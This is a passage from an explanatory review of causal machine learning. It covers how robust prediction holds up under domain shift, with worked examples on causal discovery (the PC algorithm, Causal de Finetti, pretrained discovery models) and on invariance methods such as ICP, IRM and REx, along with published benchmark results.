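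In the skin cancer example, causal knowledge helped most when the shift was moderate. With four labelled cases, the method did worse than the stable blanket at moderate shifts, and longer candidate lists widened the gap. With eight, the errors were much smaller. When the shift was large, the method rejected the bad candidates even if the list contained every subset of the features. A few labels can therefore substitute for a causal graph when the shift is large enough to be obvious.

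Kostin and colleagues then tried the method on real data, including a dataset from a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal structure is known. They used three training domains with 10,000 measurements each, a strongly shifted new domain, and 6,000 test measurements. They averaged the results over 50 runs. The model trained on the pooled source data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression with a cross-validated penalty. The two-step method had a low error with few labelled cases, and as the number of labelled cases grew, it did better than picking the best-scoring candidate.

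In a second experiment, they predicted brightness from photographs taken inside the tunnel. They trained 21 candidate models by applying ERM, IRM and group DRO to different combinations of three training domains. With all three domains, these methods produced very similar models with high errors, probably because the domains were not varied enough. Picking the best-scoring candidate sometimes did worse than using the new cases alone, but the two-step method did not.

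In a third experiment, Kostin and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, using between 5 and 60 labelled cells from the new domain. A test for stable relations across the training domains rejected every feature set, so they used all 512 subsets as candidates. The experiment therefore tests their selection method rather than causal knowledge. In all three experiments, they set the method's cut-offs with a rule of thumb that may not meet the theorem's conditions, so the proven guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the version they ran.

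A hospital with enough data of its own no longer needs the other hospitals' records. Londschien and colleagues found that for five of their databases, the records from elsewhere were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and stopped helping once a hospital had data from about 10,000 to 50,000 of its own. For predicting creatinine at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. A hospital that differs greatly from the others may therefore gain more from collecting a few hundred local cases than from a better guess about the size of the shift.

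## Can causal structure be recovered from observational data?

The causal predictor, the stable blanket and partial transportability all depend on a causal graph, which experts often cannot supply. Learning the graph from data is called causal discovery. This is impossible in general if the data are i.i.d. and nobody has intervened on the system, no matter how many records there are. It becomes possible with assumptions about the mechanisms, or with data from many groups that differ. On real data, though, current methods still get too many arrows wrong for a developer to rely on them alone.

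### Two causal models of one table

Suppose half the people in a district were exposed to a toxin (X = 1). A disease (Y = 1) affects 80% of the exposed people and 20% of the others.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 40% | 10% |
| Not exposed | 10% | 40% |

Two different causal models produce exactly this table. In the first, more obvious model, exposure causes the disease. In the second, half the people get the disease for reasons unrelated to exposure, and 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people then take a remedy that contains the toxin. If somebody exposed the whole district, 80% of people would have the disease under the first model and 50% under the second.

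A hidden common cause could also produce this table. Let U be a fair coin flip, and suppose X matches U 90% of the time and, independently, Y matches U 87.5% of the time. X and Y then agree with probability 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8, as before. Exposing everyone would again leave the disease rate at 50%.

The problem extends beyond yes-or-no variables. *CDFM* (Qiao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that any joint distribution of two variables fits a causal model in either direction, with noise independent of the cause.

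### Markov equivalence

With three or more variables, the pattern of independence between columns rules out some graphs. In the clinic where smoking causes a lung disease and the disease causes a cough, smoking and coughing are correlated, but they are independent among patients with the same disease status. The same holds if both arrows are reversed, or if the disease causes both smoking and coughing. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent, and i.i.d. data can't distinguish them without further assumptions.

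If the clinic also records tobacco-stained fingers, four graphs are Markov equivalent.

| Graph | Direct cause of the disease |
|---|---|
| stains → smoking → disease → cough | smoking |
| stains ← smoking → disease → cough (the true graph) | smoking |
| stains ← smoking ← disease → cough | none |
| stains ← smoking ← disease ← cough | cough |

A developer who wanted to use only the direct causes would therefore use smoking, nothing, or the cough, depending on the graph. We can rule out the last graph because we know from outside the table that coughing doesn't cause lung disease.

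Causal direction is easier to recover when two arrows point to the same variable. Suppose asbestos also causes the disease, and exposure to it is unrelated to smoking. The two causes are independent across the whole clinic but dependent among patients with the disease, because ill patients who don't smoke are more likely than ill smokers to have been exposed to asbestos. This pattern, called a collider, has different independences from the chains and forks above, so we can infer the direction of both arrows.

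### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses colliders to direct as many arrows as it can:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either on their own or given some set of their neighbours. Try the empty set first, then single variables, then pairs and so on, and record the set that worked.
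3. Look for trios A – B – C with no line between A and C. If B was not in the set that made A and C independent, point both arrows at B.
4. Direct any remaining line if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

In the clinic with asbestos, step 2 leaves lines between stains and smoking, smoking and disease, asbestos and disease, and disease and cough. Smoking and asbestos are independent when nothing is held fixed, so step 3 points both their arrows at the disease. Step 4 then points an arrow from the disease to the cough, because the opposite arrow would make another collider. Only the line between stains and smoking still has no direction. Recording asbestos therefore makes it possible to identify smoking and asbestos as the direct causes of the disease.

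This reasoning relies on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph's structure makes them so, never because effects happen to cancel out. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by five points, but people who take it relax their diets, which raises their blood pressure by five. The drug and blood pressure are then uncorrelated, and step 2 wrongly deletes the line between them.

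Exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a finite sample near-cancellation can also make dependent variables look independent. With 1,000 records, a test at the usual 5% level misses a true correlation of 0.03 about five times in six. Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) warn in *FoundCause* that real data often come close to violating faithfulness.

The algorithm also assumes that the dataset includes every common cause. If the clinic had not recorded smoking, stains and disease would still be correlated, and no recorded variable would explain why. Stains would also be independent of asbestos, so step 3 would point an arrow from stains to the disease, meaning that stained fingers cause lung disease. Data from more patients would only make this conclusion seem more certain. An extension called FCI allows for hidden confounders but gives less specific answers. Here it would leave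 open whether stains cause the disease or share a hidden cause with it.

### Assumptions about the noise

Assumptions about the form of the noise can determine the causal direction when independence between columns does not. In the equation Y := X₁ + N from the two-feature example, suppose X₁ and N are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. Regressing Y on X₁ leaves the residual N, which is independent of X₁. Regressing X₁ on Y gives a slope of ½ and the residual (X₁ − N)/2. This residual depends on Y, because it is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0. A linear model in which Y causes X₁, with independent noise, therefore does not fit.

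If X₁ and N followed normal distributions, the residual would be independent in both directions, so this test could not identify the causal direction. LiNGAM, which assumes linear effects, therefore also assumes non-normal noise. Other methods assume nonlinear effects with additive noise, or equal noise variances. Blöbaum and colleagues point out that such assumptions are hard to verify and that real mechanisms may violate them.

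The standard test on real data is the Tübingen collection of 108 cause-effect pairs, such as the altitude and temperature of cities, for which experts have supplied the true direction. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) compared nine methods on it in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*. The best method chose the right direction 71.5% of the time. Three scored below 50%, including LiNGAM at 49.2%, so they did no better than guessing. The collection is so small that the standard errors exceed four percentage points, but the best methods do seem to perform better than chance. Even so, 71.5% accuracy is a weak basis for deciding which features a medical model may use.

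### What groups of data points reveal

Data that are not i.i.d. can contain evidence about causal direction that i.i.d. data lack. The relevant kind is exchangeable data, whose joint distribution doesn't depend on the order of the points. Suppose somebody flips a coin to choose between an urn with 80% black balls and one with 20%, then draws repeatedly from the chosen urn, replacing the ball each time. The draws are exchangeable, so black then white is as likely as white then black. But they are not independent, because drawing a black ball makes the first urn more likely and raises the chance that the next ball is black from 50% to 68%.

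De Finetti's theorem, from 1931, shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no variables has this structure. There is some hidden quantity θ (here, the choice of urn), and the points are i.i.d. once θ is known:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ)

where μ is the distribution of θ.

Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, extend this to pairs (X, Y). They add the condition that, for every n, Y₁, …, Yₙ are independent of Xₙ₊₁ given X₁, …, Xₙ. The joint distribution then has the form

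P(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ) = ∫∫ ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, ψ) p(xᵢ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

with two hidden quantities that are independent of each other. θ sets the distribution of X, and ψ sets how Y responds to X. This is a statistical version of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, since learning one mechanism gives no information about the other.

One test of causal direction needs two people from each group, numbered 1 and 2. If X causes Y, then Y₁ is independent of X₂ given X₁. If Y causes X, then X₁ is independent of Y₂ given Y₁.

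Suppose the district in the toxin example consists of many villages, with 80% of people exposed in half of the villages and 20% in the rest. Exposure causes the disease at the same rates as before in every village, so the table for the whole district is unchanged. The sample consists of two people from each village.

| What we know | What we want to know | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 was exposed, person 2 was exposed | Is person 1 ill? | 80% |
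| Person 1 was exposed, person 2 was not | Is person 1 ill? | 80% |
| Person 1 is ill, person 2 is ill | Was person 1 exposed? | 86% |
| Person 1 is ill, person 2 is healthy | Was person 1 exposed? | 72% |

The first condition holds, but its mirror fails because a neighbour's illness suggests that exposure is common in the village, which makes it more likely that person 1 was exposed too. This pattern implies that exposure causes the disease.

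With only one person per village, the records would be i.i.d. draws from the original table, and nobody could recover the causal direction. This makes precise the complaint that the independent-sample assumption discards causal information. A developer who pools the records and deletes the village names removes the evidence of that direction. Statisticians who see dependence as a sampling problem would also keep the village names, but they would do so to split the data correctly for testing.

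The mechanisms have to vary between groups. Guo and colleagues require both mechanisms to vary, but *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that one is enough for two variables, as in the villages. The test also assumes faithfulness and no hidden confounders within a group.

If both mechanisms vary, they must vary independently, and this could easily fail. Suppose the heavily exposed villages also have worse health care, so that 90% of exposed people there get the disease, compared with 70% in the other villages. An exposed person's risk is then 89% if the second person was also exposed and 80% if not. The first condition no longer holds, even though exposure still causes the disease.

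The test also needs many groups. Brogueira and Figueiredo note that one exchangeable sequence can't reveal the asymmetry, because it contains only one draw of each hidden quantity. In simulations with two points per group, Guo and colleagues used between 100 and 4,000 groups for two variables, and accuracy approached 100% as the number of groups grew. They used 10,000 groups for three variables and 100,000 for four. There might be enough villages, schools or families for small problems, but there aren't enough hospitals. Guo and colleagues say a practical method would have to make better use of large groups. Invariant causal prediction, for example, compares whole domains to find features whose relation to the target stays the same across them.

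Grouped data can also help predict the effects of an action. *Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that learns the graph and estimates effects together. In exchangeable data, a doctor can use one patient's outcome to learn about how a treatment will affect the next, because both patients may share an unknown ψ, such as the local strain of an infection. In i.i.d. data, a doctor who already knows the distribution would learn nothing about the next patient this way.

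### Pretrained causal discovery

Recent methods train one large neural network to do causal discovery on any table of data. Developers generate a huge number of artificial causal models, simulate data from each and train the network to infer each model's causal graph from its data. The network can then infer a graph for a new table in one pass, without a separate search.

The impossibility result still applies to these networks. Qiao and colleagues, who built one of them, write that its role is "not to remove assumptions" but to learn a broad range of them. Blöbaum and colleagues say that the training data act as a prior. Given the toxin table, such a network can only favour whichever direction more often produced similar tables in training. That is a sensible guess if the artificial models resemble the real world, but we can't tell from the table whether they do.

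Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabCausal*, tested their model on simulated systems of 5 to 20 variables and on 13 public datasets that come with a reference graph. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows that the method finds. (If both shares are 40%, F1 is 0.4.)

| Method | F1, simulated data | F1, real data |
|---|---|---|
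| TabCausal | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| PC | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| LiNGAM | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Random order | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The last row is a control that puts the variables in a random order and regresses each one on those before it. On the real data, the control beat both PC and LiNGAM. TabCausal beat the control, but by much less than on simulated data.

TabCausal's score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 when Li and colleagues replaced 200 of the 1,000 simulated observations with data from interventions. On the seven real datasets that included interventions, TabCausal scored 0.42.

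The same group then compared 18 methods on a wider range of problems. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, used 1,000 abstract simulations, 100 simulations of everyday processes such as how households respond to wildfire smoke, 100 built around scientific formulas, and 13 real datasets. These are the scores of three pretrained models without interventions:

| Model | Abstract simulations | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas | Real data |
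|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The ranking on real data is the reverse of the ranking on abstract simulations. TabCausal's score on simulated data was also far below the 0.81 in its own paper, probably because the new simulations had up to 100 variables and more varied mechanisms. Interventions also helped less here, as TabCausal's score stayed at 0.50 on the abstract simulations and rose from 0.47 to 0.53 on the formulas.

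On simulated systems with 30 variables, FoundCause's score rose from 0.43 with 100 observations to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. The small last gain is roughly what one would expect if much of the remaining error came from ambiguity that more observations can't remove.

In its developers' own tests on 14 real and semi-synthetic datasets, FoundCause scored 0.531, narrowly ahead of the next method at 0.516 and much better than 0.21. The choice of datasets may account for much of the difference from 0.21, since semi-synthetic data are partly simulated. *CausalArena* also comes from the developers of a competing model, TabCausal. Without interventions, TabCausal came first on neither the abstract simulations nor the real data, but with interventions it had the highest F1 score on both.

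### Why simulated success may not carry over

Simulated data can accidentally reveal the causal order through the variables' variances. In the two-feature example with g = 1, the variances of X₁, Y and X₂ are 1, 2 and 3, because each variable includes the noise of the one before it. Sorting by variance would therefore recover the causal order without any causal reasoning. This method would stop working if someone recorded the toxin in micrograms instead of milligrams. Li and colleagues discuss this problem in both papers, and it is the reason for the random-order control.

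Pretrained models are also difficult to evaluate on simulated data, because they may have been trained on similar simulations. A good score may then show familiarity with a type of simulator rather than an ability to find causes. Developers could try to choose simulations that match the real data, but *CausalProfiler* (2025), a tool for generating simulated benchmarks, describes this as a "fundamentally underconstrained problem". Many different causal models would fit the same observations.

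The scores on real data are uncertain too. The reference graphs for the public datasets come from experts or are motivated by experiments, and nobody has independently verified that each is the true graph. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference. This uncertainty makes the low scores weaker evidence that the methods fail, but it isn't evidence that they work.

Another family of pretrained models avoids the search for a graph. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes networks that estimate how much a treatment changes an outcome, after the user identifies the treatment, outcome and background columns. The usual guarantee for such estimates requires that no hidden variable confounds the treatment and the outcome, which Stith and colleagues acknowledge is untestable in practice. If the headache survey omitted initial severity, such a model could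 still estimate that aspirin prolongs headaches. These models may well make estimation faster and more accurate, but the user still supplies much of the causal knowledge.

### What would settle the question

The impossibility result for i.i.d. data is a theorem, so experiments cannot overturn it. It is still unknown how often the extra assumptions needed to recover causal structure are close enough to true in real systems, and further comparisons of recovered graphs with graphs drawn by experts are a poor way to find out.

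A better test would be whether discovered graphs predict the results of real actions. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) argues that someone who uses a discovered graph to make decisions needs either plausible assumptions which imply that ordinary actions behave like interventions in the graph, or a record of discovered graphs predicting the results of such actions. It gives the example of a novelist whose data suggest that romance sells better than science fiction. Even if the graph is right about genre and sales, it may not predict what happens when an experienced science fiction writer attempts a romance.

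Researchers could run this test by giving each method only the observational data from many systems and recording its predictions before anyone sees the experimental results. The experiments could include gene deletions, randomised trials, and interventions on devices like the light tunnel. The methods should have to beat both ordinary regression and an expert's quick sketch of the causal graph.

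For robust prediction, the test should also give more weight to the arrows around the target. A graph of 20 variables could have an excellent F1 score and still reverse the arrow between a disease and its main symptom. A developer using that graph would treat the symptom as a cause and build the model on the feature most likely to fail. A graph with many mistakes in other arrows would still be good enough if it correctly identified the direct causes of the disease.

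## Can a learner find stable relations by comparing domains?

A developer can predict a disease without knowing its whole causal graph if they know which features keep the same relation to the disease when conditions change. With data from several domains, such as hospitals, they can look for these features directly. The main methods for finding them work if the domains differ in enough of the right ways. With too few domains, the methods may select no features or the wrong one, and the theory behind them provides few guarantees for neural networks.

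In the two-feature example, exposure X₁ causes the disease Y, which affects the symptom score X₂ with strength g. Suppose a developer has plenty of data from two clinics, one with g = 1 and the other with g = 0.5, but doesn't know which feature is the cause.

### Testing every set of features

Given all its direct causes, a target has the same distribution in every domain, as long as nothing changes its own mechanism. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, run this reasoning backwards. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), searches for sets of features that have this property. A fast version for linear models works as follows:

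1. Choose a set of features, starting with the empty set, and regress the target on it using all the data.
2. Compare the residuals across domains, and reject the set if their means or variances differ significantly.
3. Repeat for every possible set.
4. Return the features that belong to every accepted set.

| Features | Residual variance, g = 1 | Residual variance, g = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
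| None | 2 | 2 | Accepted |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | Accepted |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 1.33 | Rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.52 | 0.81 | Rejected |

ICP correctly rejects both sets that contain the symptom score. But it accepts both {X₁} and the empty set, which have no features in common, so it returns no features.

ICP is deliberately cautious. With tests at the 5% level and no hidden confounders, it returns a feature that isn't a direct cause at most 5% of the time. This is because the set of true direct causes fails its test at most 5% of the time, and whenever it passes, ICP returns only members of that set. The 5% limit holds however many other sets ICP tests.

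The empty set passes because g has no effect on the disease. Adding clinics with other values of g wouldn't help, since changes to an effect of the target can only rule out that effect as a cause. A third clinic with g = 1 and more varied exposure would help. If the variance of X₁ there were 2, the variance of Y would be 3, so the empty set would fail and ICP would return X₁. The developer would still need more than 100 patients per clinic, because with 100 the test would miss this difference more than half the time.

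Peters and colleagues prove that in linear models with normal noise, ICP can identify every direct cause if, for each feature, some domain has an intervention on that feature alone, though sometimes much less is enough. In one example, a yeast gene's activity varied more in cells where experimenters had disabled other genes than in unaltered cells, so ICP rejected the empty set. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause.

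The search takes a lot of computation, because 20 features have more than a million subsets. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that avoids testing them all when the target depends on a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. The algorithm adds one condition at a time and runs the invariance test at each step, so the running time no longer grows exponentially.

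Hidden variables are a more serious problem. *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Müller, Schmier and colleagues, 2020) points out that if an unmeasured variable confounds the target with its causes, and those causes change between domains, there may be no stable relation to find. Such confounding could explain why a test for stable relations rejected every feature set in the 2026 gene experiment by Kostin and colleagues.

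### Learning a stable representation

ICP needs meaningful features to choose from, and the individual pixels of a photograph are rarely causes of anything important. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that learns its own features. It objects to the common practice of shuffling data from different sources to make them look i.i.d., because shuffling removes the evidence of which correlations vary between sources.

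Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the error in domain e, the objective is

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training domain. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's, the best way to use the background differs between the two countries, so a representation that includes the background should violate the constraint.

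This is hard to optimise, because checking the constraint means solving another optimisation problem for each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, makes Φ the whole predictor, multiplies its output by a number w fixed at 1, and penalises any domain in which changing w would reduce the error:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The setting λ is the weight of the penalty. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on the pooled data from the two clinics gives about 0.67X₁ + 0.44X₂. This predictor would do better if its predictions were 5% smaller in the first clinic and 7% larger in the second, so IRMv1 penalises it.

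Only three linear predictors have zero IRM penalty. The first always predicts zero and has an error of 2. The second is X₁, the cause, with an error of 1 in both clinics. The third is (2/3)X₂, which uses the symptom. It has no penalty because the best slope for predicting Y from X₂ alone, 2g/(2g² + 1), is 2/3 at both g = 1 and g = 0.5. Its errors are 0.67 and 1.33, which also average 1, so IRM has no basis for choosing between the cause and the symptom. At a new clinic with g = −1, the error would still be 1 for X₁ but would be 6 for (2/3)X₂.

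The tie doesn't depend on these particular clinics. For two clinics with values g and h, the predictor with weights

(1 − 2gh)/(1 + g² + h²) on X₁ and (g + h)/(1 + g² + h²) on X₂

also has no penalty and an average error of exactly 1. (It is the same as X₁ only if h = −g.) A third clinic with any new value of g would rule it out. So would the clinic with more varied exposure, where the best slope for X₂ is 3/4 instead of 2/3.

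IRM accepts X₂ here but ICP rejects it, because IRM compares only the average outcome given the features, whereas ICP also compares the spread around that average. IRM's looser test is sometimes an advantage. If unrecorded factors made the disease more variable at one clinic, ICP would reject even the true cause, but IRM would still accept it.

The two methods also differ in how they treat a relation that has not changed yet. Suppose g = 1 in every training clinic and only the variance of exposure differs. ICP accepts both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, and returns the feature they share, X₁. IRM selects (X₁ + X₂)/2, which has a lower error and satisfies the constraint exactly, and this is the right choice if g never changes. Müller and colleagues deliberately make the same choice in their method. They argue that an effect of the target is worth using if its relation to the target is stable, as with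 a measuring device that works identically everywhere. But comparing domains cannot reveal whether a relation will change for the first time after deployment.

### Making the errors equal

Risk extrapolation (REx) uses a third definition of stability, under which a predictor should have the same error in every domain. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add up the errors in the training domains and penalise their variance:

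Σₑ Rᵉ + β × Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

REx is based on the idea that a new domain may differ from the training domains in the same direction as they differ from each other, but by more. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest error across the training domains, covers mixtures of those domains. REx is meant to cover exaggerated versions of their differences too, even if this means a higher error in the easiest domain.

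In the two clinics, REx also produces a tie, between X₁ and X₁ + (2/3)X₂. If β is very large, REx is restricted to predictors with equal errors across the clinics, and both of these have an error of 1 in each clinic.

| Predictor | Error at g = 1 | Error at g = 0.5 | No IRM penalty | No REx penalty | Error at g = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67X₁ + 0.44X₂ (ERM) | 0.52 | 0.81 | No | No | 2.9 |
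| X₁ | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| (2/3)X₂ | 0.67 | 1.33 | Yes | No | 6 |
| X₁ + (2/3)X₂ | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | 3.7 |

REx does worse when the clinics are more similar. If the second clinic had g = 0.8, REx would select 0.77X₁ + 0.68X₂ over the causal predictor, because this predictor has an error of 0.77 in both clinics and the causal predictor has an error of 1. At g = −1 the selected predictor's error would be 4.1, compared with 3.3 for ERM. The clinic with more varied exposure again solves this problem. Krueger and colleagues prove that in linear models, equal errors identify the causal coefficients if the training domains include three distinct interventions on each feature.

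Equal errors are the wrong goal when some domains are harder to predict than others. If the unexplained variation in Y is twice as large at one clinic, the causal predictor's errors are 1 and 2, and REx penalises it for the difference. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their simulations of this kind, REx did poorly and IRM did well. REx did better than IRM when the mix of inputs also changed between domains, but it still rarely succeeded. In a random search over 340 settings on three such versions of a coloured-digit task, with the training domains far apart, REx beat guessing in 4%, 24% and 2% of trials, and IRM never did.

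### How many domains are enough

Two clinics were not enough for a problem with two features, and realistic problems have many more features. For linear problems with d features, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM needs about d − r + d/r sufficiently different domains, where r is the number of independent directions the representation keeps. With d = 2 and r = 1, the formula gives three domains, as in the example. With d = 1,000 and r = 10, it gives 1,090.

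Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold for a classification model. The label has a fixed relation to some hidden features and a varying relation to others, and the learner sees a mixture of them all. If the mixture is linear and there is unlimited data from each domain, IRM's best solution uses only the stable features if and only if there are more domains than unstable features. Below that number, the best solution always uses some unstable features. There can even be a solution that uses nothing else and still has a lower training error than the best stable predictor. (The exact count depends on the model, since the two-feature example needed three domains to deal with one unstable feature.)

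Their result for nonlinear models is worse. They construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training domains, and all the features everywhere else. With 100 unstable features, this predictor can differ from the ideal one on fewer than 4 in a million training examples, so its penalty is tiny and no realistic dataset would reveal the difference. In a sufficiently different domain, its predictions are almost identical to ERM's. If the unstable correlations reverse there, it can be wrong about 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to REx and other alternatives.

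The theorem is a strong objection to the claim that IRM's objective guarantees stability. It is weaker evidence about practice, because it shows that a bad solution exists and scores well, but not that ordinary training finds it. Neural networks rarely learn a rule that switches abruptly at the edge of the training data. A developer can cite this tendency as a reason to expect that training will avoid the bad solution, but the invariance penalty does not strengthen that argument.

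The practical penalty has another flaw. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured-digit problem to two yes-or-no signals, one for shape and one for colour. The shape signal disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain. The colour signal disagrees 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other, and 90% in the new domain. The analysis assumes unlimited data for each method.

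| Method | Loss in the new domain |
|---|---|
| Full IRM | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.28 |
| IRM with the practical constraint | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 |

The practical constraint tests only whether scaling all the predictions up or down together would improve them. The predictor it selects is overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree, and these errors cancel out in both training domains. All three trained predictors give the same yes-or-no answers here, so the harm is limited to the probabilities they assign, which still matter to a doctor who has to act on them.

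A strong penalty can also make a model useless, because a model that always gives the same answer satisfies the constraint. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), one way of training with IRM's penalty gave a loss of 0.69 in training and testing on all three classification tasks, the same as predicting 50% every time. A different optimisation method reduced the test loss on one task to 0.51, close to the 0.47 of a model trained with knowledge of which features to use.

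### Different shifts need different constraints

A method may also enforce the wrong kind of stability. Many methods require learned features to be statistically independent of a nuisance, such as a photograph's background. Others require independence only among examples with the same label. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) show in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the right choice depends on why the nuisance is correlated with the label.

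In the clinic example, smoking causes a lung disease and the disease causes a cough. A developer wants a model that uses smoking and ignores the cough. Smoking and coughing are correlated overall but independent within each disease group, so a constraint that applies within those groups allows the model to use smoking. A constraint that applies across the whole clinic would force the model to discard smoking.

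Now suppose the nuisance is a factory badge that shows up on X-rays. Factory workers are more likely to wear one, and more likely to have the disease because they handle asbestos. If smoking is equally common inside and outside the factory, smoking and badges are independent across the clinic, but they are dependent among ill patients because smoking and asbestos both cause the disease. Here, only the constraint within disease groups would discard smoking.

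Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint is valid for every such case. This may explain why methods that do well on one benchmark do badly on another. Arjovsky, IRM's first author, similarly concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), that no method works for every shift and that the assumptions have to suit the task.

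Their own algorithm requires the developer to specify how each nuisance is related to the label, then applies the matching constraint. They tested it on photographs of toys in which the type of toy was correlated with the lighting. It scored 85.4% in a new domain, while the best of 15 other methods scored 66.7%. With the wrong constraint, it scored between 72.7% and 79.7%.

So choosing the right constraint added at least 5.7 points. But even with the wrong constraints, the algorithm beat every rival, probably because it had a record of the lighting in each photograph. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from extra information about the nuisance. Kaur and colleagues also tuned every method on data resembling the new domain, which a developer wouldn't usually have. And their algorithm can't protect against a nuisance that nobody recorded.

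### Whether the early results held up

The experiment that made IRM well known used Colored MNIST. In the training domains, a digit's colour predicts its label better than its shape does, but the colour correlation reverses in the test domain. Arjovsky and colleagues reported test accuracy of 66.9% for IRM and 17.1% for ERM, where the best possible stable predictor would score 75%. Krueger and colleagues reported 68.7% for REx.

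Later tests by other groups were much less favourable. Kaur and colleagues obtained 50.0% for IRM and 30.3% for REx on a version of the same task, even with 20 random choices of settings and tuning on data like the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that IRM did well only with that kind of tuning and otherwise did no better than ERM. Unsuitable data is unlikely to explain these failures, because Colored MNIST was designed to show what IRM can do.

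*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies IRM's principle to learning without labels, but the 2025 and 2026 comparisons described earlier give little sign that IRM itself has become more dependable. In these comparisons, IRM did worse than guessing on Colored MNIST, worse than ERM on ordinary images, and about the same as ERM in the light tunnel.

### A more informative experiment

The largest gap between theory and early experiments is in the number of domains needed. The theorems require this number to grow with the number of features, but Arjovsky and colleagues found that two domains were often enough. They suggested that in some problems only the causal features can have the same relation to the outcome in two different domains. If such problems are common, comparing a handful of hospitals could work. But a handful will rarely be enough if Colored MNIST is a special case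 because it has just one misleading feature.

Researchers could find out with devices like the light tunnel, where they know the true mechanisms and can change them one at a time. They would vary the number of unstable features and the number of training domains separately, and choose all settings without any data from the new domain. Changing each unstable feature directly and checking whether the model's predictions change would be a better test of success than average accuracy, because a model can score well while relying on a feature that happened not to change.

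The comparison should also include ERM trained on the same data with the nuisance randomised, for example by recolouring the digits. A developer who can name the nuisance can often do this easily. Methods that compare domains are most valuable when nobody knows what the nuisance is, so the people tuning them in the experiment should not know either.

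## Do causal predictors hold up better on real data?

Unlike photographs, tables of personal records often have columns for likely causes of the label, such as age or smoking. Researchers can pick these out by hand, train one model on them and another on all the features, and compare the two in a new domain. In the largest comparison of this kind, the models that used every feature did better, both in the domains they trained on and in new ones. Defenders of causal prediction have good explanations for this result, but few examples of causal predictors doing better on natural data.

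### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 tasks from public data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The type of domain varies by task. For income, they trained on most regions of the United States and tested on New England. For unemployment, they tested on people without a high school diploma.

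They read the research on each target, consulted a medical practitioner about the intensive-care data, and sorted the features into groups:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- Arguably causal features include all of the causal ones. They also include features that may both affect the target and respond to it, and features that plausibly affect it.
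- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the target, and it is hard to argue that they cause it.

Obesity, for example, raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight, so obesity is only arguably causal.

| | Diabetes | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Racial groups | US regions |
| Causal | Sex, education, former smoking, marital status | Age, sex, race, place of birth |
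| Added as arguably causal | Obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health, use of health care | Education, occupation, working hours, English, citizenship and others |
| Anti-causal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance | Buying one's own insurance, Medicaid, looking for work |
| All features | 25 | 23 |
| Arguably causal features | 17 | 15 |

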